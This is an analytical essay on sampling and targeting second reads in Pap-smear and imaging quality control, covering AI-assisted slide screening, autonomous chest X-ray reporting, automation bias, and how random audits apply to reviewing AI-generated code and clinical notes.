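Suppose that 10 percent of a laboratory's negative smears come from women with a history, and that missed high-grade lesions are as common in each group as in Raab's study. (The split is invented.)

| | With a history | Without a history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smears read as negative | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Share with a missed high-grade lesion | 0.40% | 0.04% |
| Missed high-grade lesions | 40 | 36 |
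| Smears re-read to find one | 250 | 2,500 |

The low-risk women have 36 of the 76 missed lesions, or 47 percent. Their share would be 66 percent if only one woman in 20 had a history, and 29 percent if one in five did. It still makes sense to spend more time on the high-risk smears, because reviewers find ten times as many missed lesions per hour there. But the low-risk group has nearly as many missed lesions, which just take longer to find.

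Italian breast screening provides a real example with a much weaker flag. Radiologists there sometimes report a mammogram as negative but ask the woman to come back early. *Incidence, detection, and tumour stage of breast cancer* compared 2,557 of these women with 127,936 who had an ordinary negative report. At the next screen, radiologists found cancer in 7.0 per 1,000 of the flagged women and 4.2 per 1,000 of the rest. The radiologists' doubts seem justified, especially since the flagged women typically came back after one year and the others after two. But the flagged women had only 18 of the 557 cancers, so a department that re-read only their mammograms could have caught at most 3 percent of the total, though many of the 557 were probably new tumours and not misses.

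HPV status is a far better guide, but the low-risk group still has some disease. *Risk of cervical precancer among HPV–negative women in the Netherlands* followed 18,448 women for 14 years after a negative HPV test. Doctors diagnosed 57 with the most severe grade of precancer and five with cancer, or about one in 300 altogether. New infections during those years could account for many of these cases, so the total is an upper limit on what a reader might have missed at the start.

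### Blind spots in selection rules

Laboratories build selection rules from known errors. If the laboratory in the table re-reads only the smears of women with a history, it will find up to 40 missed lesions a year, all in these women. From its records, the rule will then appear to catch everything. If the laboratory uses those lesions to refine the rule or train software, the next version will focus even more on the same women.

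The laboratory would also be slow to notice a new kind of error. Suppose a fault in the staining makes abnormal cells harder to see on every slide. Nine-tenths of the affected slides would come from women without a history, and nobody would look at them again until some of those women had an abnormal test or a biopsy.

A rule for choosing which cases to review can also miss the same lesions as the first reader. Software that mostly detects the kinds of lesion that people detect will give low scores to the ones that people miss. Mammography may be an example. Reviewing only the studies with Transpara's top score would cover most of the cancers that radiologists find at screening but leave out over half of the interval cancers, though many of those probably showed nothing that a second reader could have seen.

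*Performance and Reproducibility of Gynecologic Cytology Interpretation Using the FocalPoint System* (Stein, Fregnani and colleagues, 2013) reports where a ranking machine put abnormal Pap slides. The machine, AutoPap's successor FocalPoint, sorted about 10,000 slides from a Brazilian cancer hospital into fifths, from most to least suspicious. Cytotechnologists then read the slides with the machine's guidance.

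| Reading | Top two fifths | Bottom three fifths | Not ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSIL (120 slides) | 108 (90%) | 5 (4%) | 7 (6%) |
| LSIL (158) | 138 (87%) | 17 (11%) | 3 (2%) |
| ASC-H (114) | 90 (79%) | 21 (18%) | 3 (3%) |
| ASC-US (106) | 83 (78%) | 16 (15%) | 7 (7%) |
| Atypical glandular cells (13) | 8 (62%) | 3 (23%) | 2 (15%) |
| Cancer (3) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The ranking worked well for high-grade lesions (HSIL). None were in the lowest fifth, though five were in the third and fourth fifths. According to the paper's discussion, every HSIL that wasn't in the top two fifths was in the unranked group, but this contradicts the paper's table. Glandular changes ranked lower, as they had in the AutoPap company's trial, although 13 slides is a very small sample.

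Two of the three cancers had no rank. Stein and colleagues explain that slides were usually unranked because their abnormal cells were so numerous and varied that the machine flagged the slide for a full human reading. A laboratory that re-read only "the top fifth" would skip these slides, so it needs a separate policy for cases that its rule can't score.

These figures probably make the ranking look better than it is. The cytotechnologists relied on FocalPoint to show them where to look, so if it missed a lesion, the study may have counted the slide as normal.

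*A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019) reduced this problem by checking what happened to the women later. It compared 8,130 Welsh slides that FocalPoint had put in its lowest-risk category with 93,473 that people had screened as negative. After three years, precancers were about half as common in the FocalPoint group, while cancers were about equally common. That is reassuring, but the lowest-risk category contained about 18 percent of the scanned slides, so at half the usual rate it would account for roughly a tenth of the later precancers. Stein and colleagues cite a less favourable British trial of 73,266 slides, in which automated screening was 8 percent less sensitive than manual screening.

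### Estimating the overall error rate

A laboratory can target its second readings and still measure its error rate if it also re-reads a random sample of the remaining slides. This is called stratified sampling. The laboratory divides its slides into groups, or strata, and re-reads a known share of each.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 negative slides and a rule flags 10,000 of them. Three percent of the flagged slides contain a missed lesion (LSIL or worse), compared with 0.3 percent of the rest. Those rates are close to what Sturgis and colleagues found in HPV-positive women and in routine quality control. The laboratory has capacity for 10,000 second readings and splits them equally between the two groups. For now, assume that reviewers find every miss.

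| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative slides | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Slides re-read | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 18 | |
| Misses found | 150 | 15 | 165 |
| Weight of each miss | 2 | 18 | |
| Estimated misses | 300 | 270 | 570 |

Dividing the 165 misses by the 10,000 slides re-read gives an error rate of 1.65 percent, nearly three times the true rate of 0.57 percent. The raw figure is too high because half of the re-read slides came from a group that makes up only a tenth of all slides.

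Weighting each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection solves this. A miss among the flagged slides counts as two, because the laboratory re-read half of that group, and a miss among the others counts as 18. The total is 570 misses, 300 among the flagged slides and 270 among the others.

To get a margin of error, the laboratory calculates a variance for each group and adds them up. If a group has N slides, of which reviewers re-read n and find misses in a share p, the variance of its estimated number of misses is about

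N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n

This comes to 291 for the flagged group and 4,576 for the other. The square root of their sum is 70, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 570 ± 137, or 433 to 707 misses.

A simple random sample of 10,000 slides would give an estimate of 570 ± 140 misses. The two designs are almost equally precise, but the laboratory finds 165 misses with the stratified sample, nearly three times the total of about 57 it would find with the simple one.

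*Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* describes a design of this kind, with re-reading of every negative from high-risk clinics and 5 percent of the rest. A laboratory that copied it would count each miss from a high-risk clinic once and each miss from elsewhere 20 times. The method requires every slide to have a known chance of selection. Slides that a supervisor adds because they looked odd have no known weight, so the laboratory should correct any errors on them but leave them out of the estimate.

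Real reviewers also overlook misses, so the laboratory has to divide its estimates by their sensitivity. It should use a separate sensitivity for each group, because reviewers may be less alert when they expect to find nothing. In the trial that Renshaw and colleagues analysed, reviewers found 66 percent of the misses when AutoPap directed the re-reading and 27 percent in routine re-reading. If those figures applied here, the estimates would rise to about 455 misses among the flagged slides (300 ÷ 0.66) and 1,000 among the low-risk slides (270 ÷ 0.27). The low-risk slides would then account for 69 percent of all misses, compared with 47 percent before the correction.

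Borrowed sensitivities are uncertain, so the true interval would be much wider than ± 137.

### Testing the rule on the cases it leaves out

The 5,000 unflagged slides also test the selection rule. The estimate of 270 misses among unflagged slides has an interval of about 137 to 403, so the rule selects between 43 and 69 percent of all misses. Re-reading more flagged slides would barely narrow that range.

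An early study of HPV testing checked its rule in this way by re-reading smears from both HPV-positive and HPV-negative women. According to the abstract on Stanford Health Care's website, one pathologist found precancerous changes in 40 percent of the HPV-positive women whose smears a private laboratory had read as benign, and a second pathologist found them in 20 percent. In the HPV-negative group, the pathologists' results did not differ significantly from the laboratory's. HPV status therefore seemed a good way to choose smears for re-reading, but the reported statistics imply that the study had only about 15 to 20 HPV-positive women. If the HPV-negative group was equally small, even finding no precancerous changes in it would be consistent with a miss rate of about 14 percent.

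A laboratory can use the rule of three to work out how many slides it must re-read without finding an error before that result is good evidence that errors are rare. The table applies the rule to the 90,000 unflagged slides.

| Unflagged slides re-read without finding a miss | Misses that could remain if reviewers find them all | Misses that could remain if reviewers find 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
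| 300 | 900 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 900 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 300 |
| 9,000 | 30 | 100 |

Even if reviewers re-read 300 unflagged slides and find no misses, the unflagged group could still contain three times as many misses as the flagged one. To be confident that the rule selects at least 90 percent of all misses, the laboratory would have to show that no more than about 33 are in the unflagged group. That takes about 8,000 re-readings with no misses found if reviewers catch every miss, or about 26,000 if they catch 30 percent. Few laboratories could do this in a year, though they could combine several years' results if the rule and the patients stayed much the same.

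*Annual Papanicolaou screening for 5 years among human papillomavirus-negative women* describes a similar check on patients. Researchers in Hannover followed women who had tested negative for HPV and had a normal Pap test, and found no moderate or severe precancer in five years. They also picked 605 of the women at random for retesting that included colposcopy, a direct examination of the cervix under magnification, which can reveal lesions that re-reading the same slide can't. Only 292 women agreed, and finding no cases among 292 is consistent with a rate of up to 1 percent. Finding none among the 3,406 women who had at least one further Pap test lowers that limit to about 0.09 percent, which is still twice Raab's rate for women without a history.

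The Hannover sample was also less random than it looked, because the women who refused may have differed from those who came. Skipped scans cause the same problem in radiology.

If re-reading the sample reveals errors, the laboratory has to decide whether to re-read the rest of the group. British laboratories faced this decision in the 1990s, when scandals over misread smears led to re-readings of thousands of old slides. Turner, Brennan and Dixon (1999), in *Final Report to the NHS Cervical Screening Programme*, recommended that a laboratory re-read a sample of about 2,000 slides before committing to re-read 10,000. If 10 of the 2,000 had a moderate or severe abnormality, the best estimate for the full 10,000 would be 50, with a plausible range of 19 to 81. Finding each one could therefore cost anywhere from £754 to £3,168.

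Turner and colleagues also show that a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If one slide in a sample of 200 is abnormal, their formula gives a range of 0 to 148 abnormal slides in the full 10,000. That range is too narrow, because the formula is reliable only when a sample contains more than about five abnormal slides. An exact calculation gives about 1 to 275.

At an error rate of 0.05 percent, slightly above Raab's figure for low-risk women, the estimated cost was nearly £13,000 per abnormality found. Without a random sample of its unselected slides, a laboratory can only assume that its own rate is that low. If the sample confirmed it, the laboratory would have a decent argument for not re-reading the rest.

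A random sample can also suggest a better rule for targeting review. In its advice on laboratories that regulators had closed, CDC noted that an initial re-reading may show that errors cluster around a few clinics or a particular screener. Health officials can then concentrate on slides from those clinics or that screener. If the errors are spread throughout the laboratory, officials can broaden the re-reading or ask women to come back for a new test.

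### One sample for two jobs

The eCFR requires the random selection in the American 10 percent review to include high-risk patients, so the review has to both measure errors and catch them. New York's version is more confusing because a proposed standard in the New York State Department of Health's *CYPA comments 2015* (2016) is titled "Targeted Re-examination" but would have laboratories select cases at random.

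The federal statistics also mix the two aims. Each laboratory must count the negatives that "any rescreen" changed to LSIL or worse, so random checks, high-risk checks and five-year look-backs appear to go into one total. A laboratory that diagnosed more cancers than usual in a year would look back at more old slides, so it would probably report more changed negatives that year even if its screeners had been just as accurate.

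The loss from using one sample for both purposes depends on how a laboratory divides its re-readings. The next table uses the same 100,000 slides with 570 misses and again assumes perfect reviewers.

| Flagged / unflagged slides re-read | Misses found | 95% interval for all misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 / 0 | 300 | no estimate possible |
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 273 | about 360 to 1,090 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 165 | 433 to 707 |
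| 2,500 / 7,500 | 98 | 449 to 691 |
| Simple random sample (about 1,000 / 9,000) | 57 | 430 to 710 |

The most precise of these splits uses only a quarter of the re-readings on flagged slides and finds a third as many misses as re-reading every flagged slide. Going from an even split to 9,000 flagged slides catches 108 more misses but makes the interval more than twice as wide. Replacing the last 1,000 unflagged slides with flagged ones would catch only 27 more misses and leave the laboratory with no information about misses in the unflagged 90 percent of its slides, which isn't worthwhile unless it has recently measured them some other way.

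An American laboratory can't choose freely among these splits, because it must select the 10 percent it re-reads from the total caseload. It can re-read that random tenth first, record the results separately, and then re-read the remaining flagged slides. In the example, this takes 19,000 readings, finds 327 misses and narrows the estimate to 570 ± 96. The extra 9,000 readings would take one cytotechnologist at least 90 working days.

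## Re-reading when an AI system has read the case first

In both fields, software now does part of the first reading. Some programs clear a case without anyone looking at it, some choose which parts of a slide a person sees, and some suggest an answer to someone who has the whole image. The software's role determines which of its mistakes a second reader can find.

### Pap slides that nobody reads

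FocalPoint, the machine that ranks Pap slides by suspicion, can also classify the least suspicious ones as negative, with "no further review" needed. Titus reported in 2006 that Kaiser's laboratory in northern California archived about 20 percent of its cases this way, without a cytotechnologist examining them. American laboratories could set the machine to clear up to 25 percent, and many European ones went as high as 50 percent.

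David Wilbur, a Boston pathologist whose laboratory also used FocalPoint, saw two advantages besides saving labour. Screeners can't raise false alarms about slides they don't read, and the remaining slides include a higher share of abnormal ones, which he thought kept screeners alert. The second effect is probably small. If 5 percent of slides are abnormal and the machine correctly clears a fifth of all slides, the abnormal share of the rest rises only to 6.25 percent.

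The 10 percent review may not cover the cleared slides. Read literally, the federal rule includes only slides that a person has called negative, and the College of American Pathologists' checklist refers to "each cytotechnologist's" negatives, according to PathologyOutlines.

A laboratory can still sample the slides it archives. If it archives 20,000 a year, re-reads a random 1,000 and finds no lesions, then by the rule of three up to 60 slides with lesions could remain in the group, even if the reviewers miss nothing. To show that the group is almost free of disease, a laboratory needs to follow the women for years, as the Welsh study of FocalPoint's lowest-risk slides did.

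### Sixty images from one slide

With Hologic's Genius system, which American laboratories have been able to use since 2024, a person still decides every result. The system scans the slide, which holds between 5,000 and 100,000 cells, and an algorithm picks out those that seem most relevant. The screener sees a gallery of 30 images and can open 30 more, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. The screener can also move around the image of the whole slide.

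Hologic's instructions for users, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), require screeners to look at the entire gallery of images, because their order does not show which matter most. If screeners are still unsure of the diagnosis, they must examine the glass slide under a microscope.

Suppose a slide contains eight abnormal cells. If the algorithm puts three of them in the gallery and the screener thinks they are harmless, a colleague who looks at the same gallery might correct the mistake. But if the algorithm picks none of the eight, the colleague will see the same normal cells and will probably agree with the first result, so the laboratory would record an agreement between two people who hadn't seen any of the abnormal cells.

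Only a search of the rest of the slide can reveal that kind of error. In principle a reviewer could search the digital image, but Hologic warns that nobody has evaluated how well the system performs when people use the whole image without the gallery. Using a microscope also avoids faults in the scan, such as an out-of-focus cluster of cells. Some faults are obvious because they prevent imaging. CAP Today reported that in one validation, 21 of 909 archived slides (2.3 percent) had problems that prevented initial imaging, such as focus errors or unreadable barcodes. A few blurred cells would be harder to notice if the slide scanned well enough to produce a gallery.

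### What the microscope caught

The trial behind Genius's authorisation gives an idea of how much a full reading could add. Each of four laboratories had three pairs of readers, with a cytotechnologist and a pathologist in each pair. Every pair read all of their laboratory's slides by microscope, then with an older imaging system, and then with Genius, waiting at least two weeks between rounds. An expert panel decided the correct result for each of the 1,994 slides.

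FDA's tables compare each pair's microscope and Genius results on the same slide. The next table counts readings, so each slide appears three times.

| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Called negative with Genius | Of these, also called negative by microscope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASC-US | 459 | 113 | 49 |
| Atypical glandular cells | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| LSIL | 579 | 11 | 2 |
| ASC-H | 210 | 19 | 9 |
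| HSIL | 762 | 23 | 1 |
| Cancer | 96 | 4 | 1 |

Readers called 27 HSILs and cancers negative with Genius, but the same readers had flagged 25 of them when they used a microscope. Routine manual re-reading did far worse in the AutoPap trial, where it found only 27 percent of missed slides.

Laboratories are unlikely to do as well in their 10 percent review, because more than a third of the trial's slides were abnormal and nobody had already called them negative when the readers used the microscope. Reading with Genius also caught microscope misses almost as well, since readers flagged 22 of the 23 HSILs that they had called negative by microscope. This suggests that many of the misses were lapses that any fresh reading might have corrected, whether or not the algorithm had left out the abnormal cells. A laboratory could find out whether the algorithm had left them out by checking the gallery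 for the cells seen under the microscope.

Readers recognised 81.5 percent of HSILs and cancers as such with Genius and 74.0 percent by microscope, but nearly all of the gain came from one laboratory, where the figure rose from 54.4 percent by microscope to 83.8 percent with Genius. The other three laboratories together scored 80.7 percent with Genius and 80.1 percent by microscope, and at one of them the figure fell from 87.4 to 77.5 percent with Genius. A laboratory that adopts the system therefore can't assume that it will get the average benefit, and has to re-read some of its own slides to find out.

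### Half a slide each

Federal rules limit a screener to 100 slides a day. FDA counts each Genius case as half a slide, so a screener can read up to 200 cases a day with Genius. A case that the screener reads both digitally and on glass counts as one and a half slides.

Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, timed readers on 1,500 consecutive cases at a large commercial laboratory. Screeners averaged 65 seconds per case with Genius and 133 seconds with the older imaging system, which directs them to 22 areas of the slide. But readers called 10.0 percent of cases abnormal with Genius and 6.3 percent with the older system, compared with 5.8 percent in the laboratory's original reports. The additional abnormal calls made more work for pathologists, which offset some of the time saved on screening.

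ProPath, a laboratory in Dallas, switched to Genius in August 2024. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, report that the average screener's daily caseload rose from 74.5 to 94.7, and that the share of cases reported as ASC-US or worse rose from 4.9 to 6.4 percent. They interpret the second change as better detection of disease, but they did not check the results against biopsies, so some of it could be false alarms. (Hologic employees co-wrote both papers.)

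For quality control, the Dallas laboratory re-examines the full glass slide under a microscope, which is the right way to find cells that the algorithm left out. These re-readings covered 65,060 cases, or 12.7 percent of the total, over a period that began well before the switch. Weatherhead and colleagues do not say how many results the re-readings changed. Comparing that number before and after August 2024 would provide some of the best available evidence on what American screeners miss with Genius.

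The microscope check also takes more time relative to the first reading as that reading gets faster. If a screener calls 200 Genius cases negative in a day, re-reading a tenth of them on glass takes a colleague a fifth of a day. With ordinary screening, the same check takes a tenth of a day for each day of first reading. Laboratories that are short of staff will be tempted to re-read from the gallery instead, which would save time but miss whatever the algorithm left out.

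For screeners who are new to such machines, New York requires laboratories to reassess personal workload limits every three months during the first year, instead of every six. The revisions that the New York State Department of Health proposed in August 2026 would keep this rule.

Federal policy now restricts remote review of digital cytology slides, even though digital slides should make it easy to get a second opinion from someone in another city. In September 2025, the Medicare agency announced that it would end a pandemic-era policy that let people review these slides away from their laboratory (ASCP, *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images*, 2025). The 1988 law requires all cytology screening to take place on the premises of a certified laboratory, so the agency concluded that it could not make the exception permanent. The change took effect in March 2026 (CAP Today,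 *In support of remote cytology workflows*, 2026), and a remote reviewer's site now needs its own certificate.

### Chest X-rays that software reports as normal

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. It issues a report only if it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence, and the rest go to radiologists. The most important measure of its safety is the share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal, but studies and press coverage often report other figures first.

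Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), one of whom worked for Oxipit, ran the software on 10,000 old X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. Oxipit's summary gives a sensitivity of 99.8 percent among the 9,579 that met the study's criteria. The software correctly cleared 1,692 X-rays, about 36 percent of the normal ones, and wrongly cleared nine. So about 0.5 percent of the cleared X-rays were abnormal, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.0 percent. According to the company, none of the nine showed a critical finding.

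Even this count may be too low. Experts re-read the X-rays that the software called normal but the original report did not. If they did not also re-read the ones both had called normal, an X-ray with a nodule that the software and the first radiologist both missed would have counted as correctly cleared.

A larger study found a lower rate of serious errors. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes 9,821 X-rays that ChestLink called normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality on 426 of them (4.3 percent), and 15 of these disagreements (0.15 percent of the total) were clinically significant. (The article also describes clinicians as having considered all 9,821 normal, which can't be right if they reported abnormalities on 426.) In the RADPEER-style studies, human radiologists' rates of serious discrepancies were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8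 percent. But those studies covered all kinds of scans, while ChestLink clears only the X-rays that look most plainly normal. A fairer comparison would be with radiologists' errors on the same X-rays.

The 1,529 patients in a Danish study were much sicker. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* lists 1,100 abnormal X-rays, 617 of them critical, and 429 normal ones. The software flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal X-rays, so it missed about ten. According to AuntMinnie, it could have removed up to 28 percent of the normal ones, or about 120, from radiologists' work. Those figures imply that about 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared, or 8 percent, were abnormal.

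Misses are more frequent where disease is common, as in Pap tests from high-risk clinics, and nearly three-quarters of these X-rays were abnormal. If the same software read 10,000 X-rays of which only 10 percent were abnormal, it would wrongly clear 9 and correctly clear about 2,500, so under 0.4 percent of the X-rays it cleared would be abnormal.

Louis Plesner, who led the Danish study, said that his team "could not find a single chest x-ray" on which the software had made a major mistake. The study included 617 critical X-rays, so that result is still consistent with the software missing one in 200. The radiologists' original reports were much less sensitive than the software, although some of the findings they left out may have been old or unimportant.

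According to RSNA, Plesner's group later compared the severity of errors made by software and by radiologists, using X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. The radiologist who graded each miss did not know whether a person or the software had made it, a sensible precaution because people might judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a colleague's.

### Monitoring software after it goes live

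Oxipit introduces ChestLink at a hospital in stages. The company first tests it on the hospital's old X-rays. The software then runs in the background while radiologists report every X-ray as usual, and the company and the hospital examine any case where the two disagree. Finally, the software begins to issue its own reports. The company says its auditing tools and periodic audits continue during this stage.

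The background stage is a good test because a radiologist independently reads every X-ray. But once the software reports on its own, cleared X-rays have no radiologist's report to compare with the software's result. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements could miss every error the software made in them. Re-reading a random sample of cleared X-rays would solve this problem, but Oxipit's description of the audits does not mention doing so.

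Suppose a hospital's software clears 10,000 X-rays a year and makes significant mistakes on 0.15 percent of them, or 15. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two of these mistakes on average and would have a 22 percent chance of containing none. As in reviews of individual readers, the sample would be much better at exposing a serious failure than a small change. If the software performed badly on images from a new X-ray machine and its error rate jumped to 3 percent, a sample of 100 cleared X-rays would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake.

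The hospital could do this by sending a random share of cleared X-rays to its radiologists' ordinary worklist, without marking them. The radiologists would read them as carefully as any others, since they wouldn't know the software had already called them normal. To find rarer errors, the hospital could also follow the patients whose X-rays were cleared, and pull the earlier X-ray of anyone who later turns out to have lung cancer.

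The rules for Genius mostly leave monitoring to the laboratory. Hologic warns that performance may vary with patients and reading practices, and tells laboratories to use the quality controls that federal law already requires. It suggests they consider re-reading some cases when a screener starts using the system, but lets them decide how many. Laboratories should consider voluntarily reporting a malfunction to FDA if it causes or could cause harm. But a screener who misses a lesion because the gallery did not show it might never know there was anything to report.

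FDA also records that the authorised version of the algorithm will stay locked, so it won't keep learning from the slides it reads. This prevents one source of unexpected change, but a laboratory's patients, staff and slide preparation can still change.

### What a wrong answer does to the reader

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence in front of you contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a much-cited experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast imaging, and saw a suggested rating for each. They thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

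| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are huge, but they overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so their unaided accuracy was probably below 80 percent. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 65 percent of the mammograms correctly on their own, for instance, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, not 37. A rating can also be wrong by one step on the scale without changing the patient's care.

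Other experiments found the same weakness. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment that measured people's accuracy before and after they saw AI feedback. The feedback was a heat map and a yes-or-no decision. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

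Answering first may have protected the participants, because they then had to change their minds to follow the AI. But the two experiments used different images, readers and tasks, so a direct test would need to vary only when readers see the AI's answer. Results from complete programmes are more reassuring than Dratsch's table. In the Genius trial, readers called 3.0 percent of HSILs negative with either method, and radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers when they could see the AI's score. But these averages include many cases where the AI was right, so they can't show how often people made a mistake by following it.

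### When to show the AI's answer

A radiologist using AI to make a diagnosis has different needs from a reviewer checking the AI's work. On the figures from the 2025 experiment, AI feedback would improve a reader's overall accuracy unless the AI was wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases (13.4 ÷ 18.2), so a diagnostician should usually want to see it. But a reviewer's main job is to notice when the AI is wrong, and in those cases seeing its answer does harm. When the AI is right, seeing its answer helps the reviewer mainly by preventing false objections.

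It is safer for the reviewer to examine the case and record a finding before seeing the AI's. If the two findings conflict, the reviewer can look again, and another person can decide the hard cases. This keeps most of the benefit of the AI's suggestions, since a heat map can still point to something the reviewer overlooked.

The reviewer's first answer should stay on record, because people change their minds for good and bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, some trainees changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they felt, trust in the AI was the main reason. A department that keeps the first and final answers can later check which changes were improvements.

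Hiding the software's result from the reviewer is difficult. A reviewer who receives only X-rays that the software has cleared knows the result for each one, so the pile needs to include some that it did not clear. With Genius, the gallery shows the cells that the algorithm selected as important, and that selection influences anyone who uses the gallery, so an independent check has to start from the whole slide.

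## Sampling and targeting in the review of other AI outputs

AI systems now write code, clinical notes, answers to customers and decisions about individual cases, and people are supposed to check the results. In some workplaces, reviewers already have more of this output than they can read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged. By the end of the study, about 90 percent of the changes were labeled as written by AI. The total number of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

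| Share of code changes | At first | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| – with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| – approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in volume. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that got no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, even though the number that people commented on also rose, from about 39 to about 65.

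The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that many defects never lead to a reversal. Checking a random sample of the unreviewed changes would have been more informative. If careful reviewers had read 300 of them and found no serious defects, the company could have been fairly confident that the rate of serious defects was below 1 percent, provided the reviewers missed none.

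### What carries over from Pap tests and scans

Reviewing a random sample of slides or clinical notes can correct only the errors in that sample. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They produced 7,545 notes in two months of 2024 and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7 percent. If the evaluated notes were typical, the evaluation could have caught no more than about 4.7 percent of the errors. It was much better suited to finding common problems. A fault in 1 percent of all notes would have had a 97 percent chance of appearing among the 356, compared with 30 percent for a fault in one note per thousand.

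People also overlook many errors in AI-written text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That is close to the 27 percent that routine re-reading found in the AutoPap trial, though the tasks have little in common. Most hospitals that use AI scribes don't know what share of the errors their doctors catch. *From authoring to editing* points out that deployment studies have measured documentation time and the burden on doctors, but not whether doctors catch the mistakes.

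We infer from Pap screening that reviewers will do even worse when AI errors are rare. The physicians missed a lot, but their result doesn't show how performance changes with the error rate.

Some researchers who study AI outputs also argue that targeted review needs a random check. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, ran eight speech-recognition systems on 50 recordings of medical lectures and similar talks. They proposed that people check the words on which the systems disagree. But all eight systems made the same error in 78 places, so they also recommend periodic random audits of the passages that look reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests a design in which an AI system rates every output and experts rate a planned subsample. The aim is still to estimate how experts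 would rate the outputs, and the AI ratings help make that estimate more precise. This design is closely related to the weighted samples that a Pap laboratory could use.

### How a deployed model differs from a screener

A cytotechnologist may slow down because a colleague could check any slide. It is fairly safe to infer that a deployed model won't take more care because people review 5 percent of its outputs, so random review loses its value as a deterrent. But measuring performance is a little easier with a model. A laboratory has to hide which slides it will re-read, whereas a company can choose its sample after the model has finished, when the choice can't affect how well it did.

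Review can still influence the people who deploy the model. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets some AI-written code changes go live without human review. Engineers write reusable instructions, called runbooks, for Meta's AI coding tool. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people rarely reversed or rejected them. An engineer who wants a runbook's changes to keep skipping human review has a reason to write it carefully.

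A model can also change suddenly when its developer updates it, and *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* warns that performance may change substantially as a result. People's error rates drift too, but a small laboratory can usually pool several years of results on the same staff. An organization that pools a model's results from before and after an update may be averaging the error rates of two quite different systems.

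This makes continuing random review more necessary, because last year's error rate may no longer apply and a targeting rule based on the old version's mistakes may select the wrong outputs. But with a small sample, reviewers are slow to detect a change. Suppose they check 100 random outputs a week and find 30 percent of the errors in them. If an update doubles the error rate from 2 to 4 percent, they will find about 12 errors in the next ten weeks instead of six. An alarm set to go off at 11 errors in that period would detect the doubling only about two-thirds of the time.

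The organization could run a faster test, one that would be impossible with human readers, by putting 1,000 old inputs through both versions and having people review the cases where the answers differ in substance. It would still need random samples of new work, since the old inputs may not resemble next month's.

Software can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. Fox and colleagues report an audit of three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. Two of the three described a physical examination in their notes for telephone consultations.

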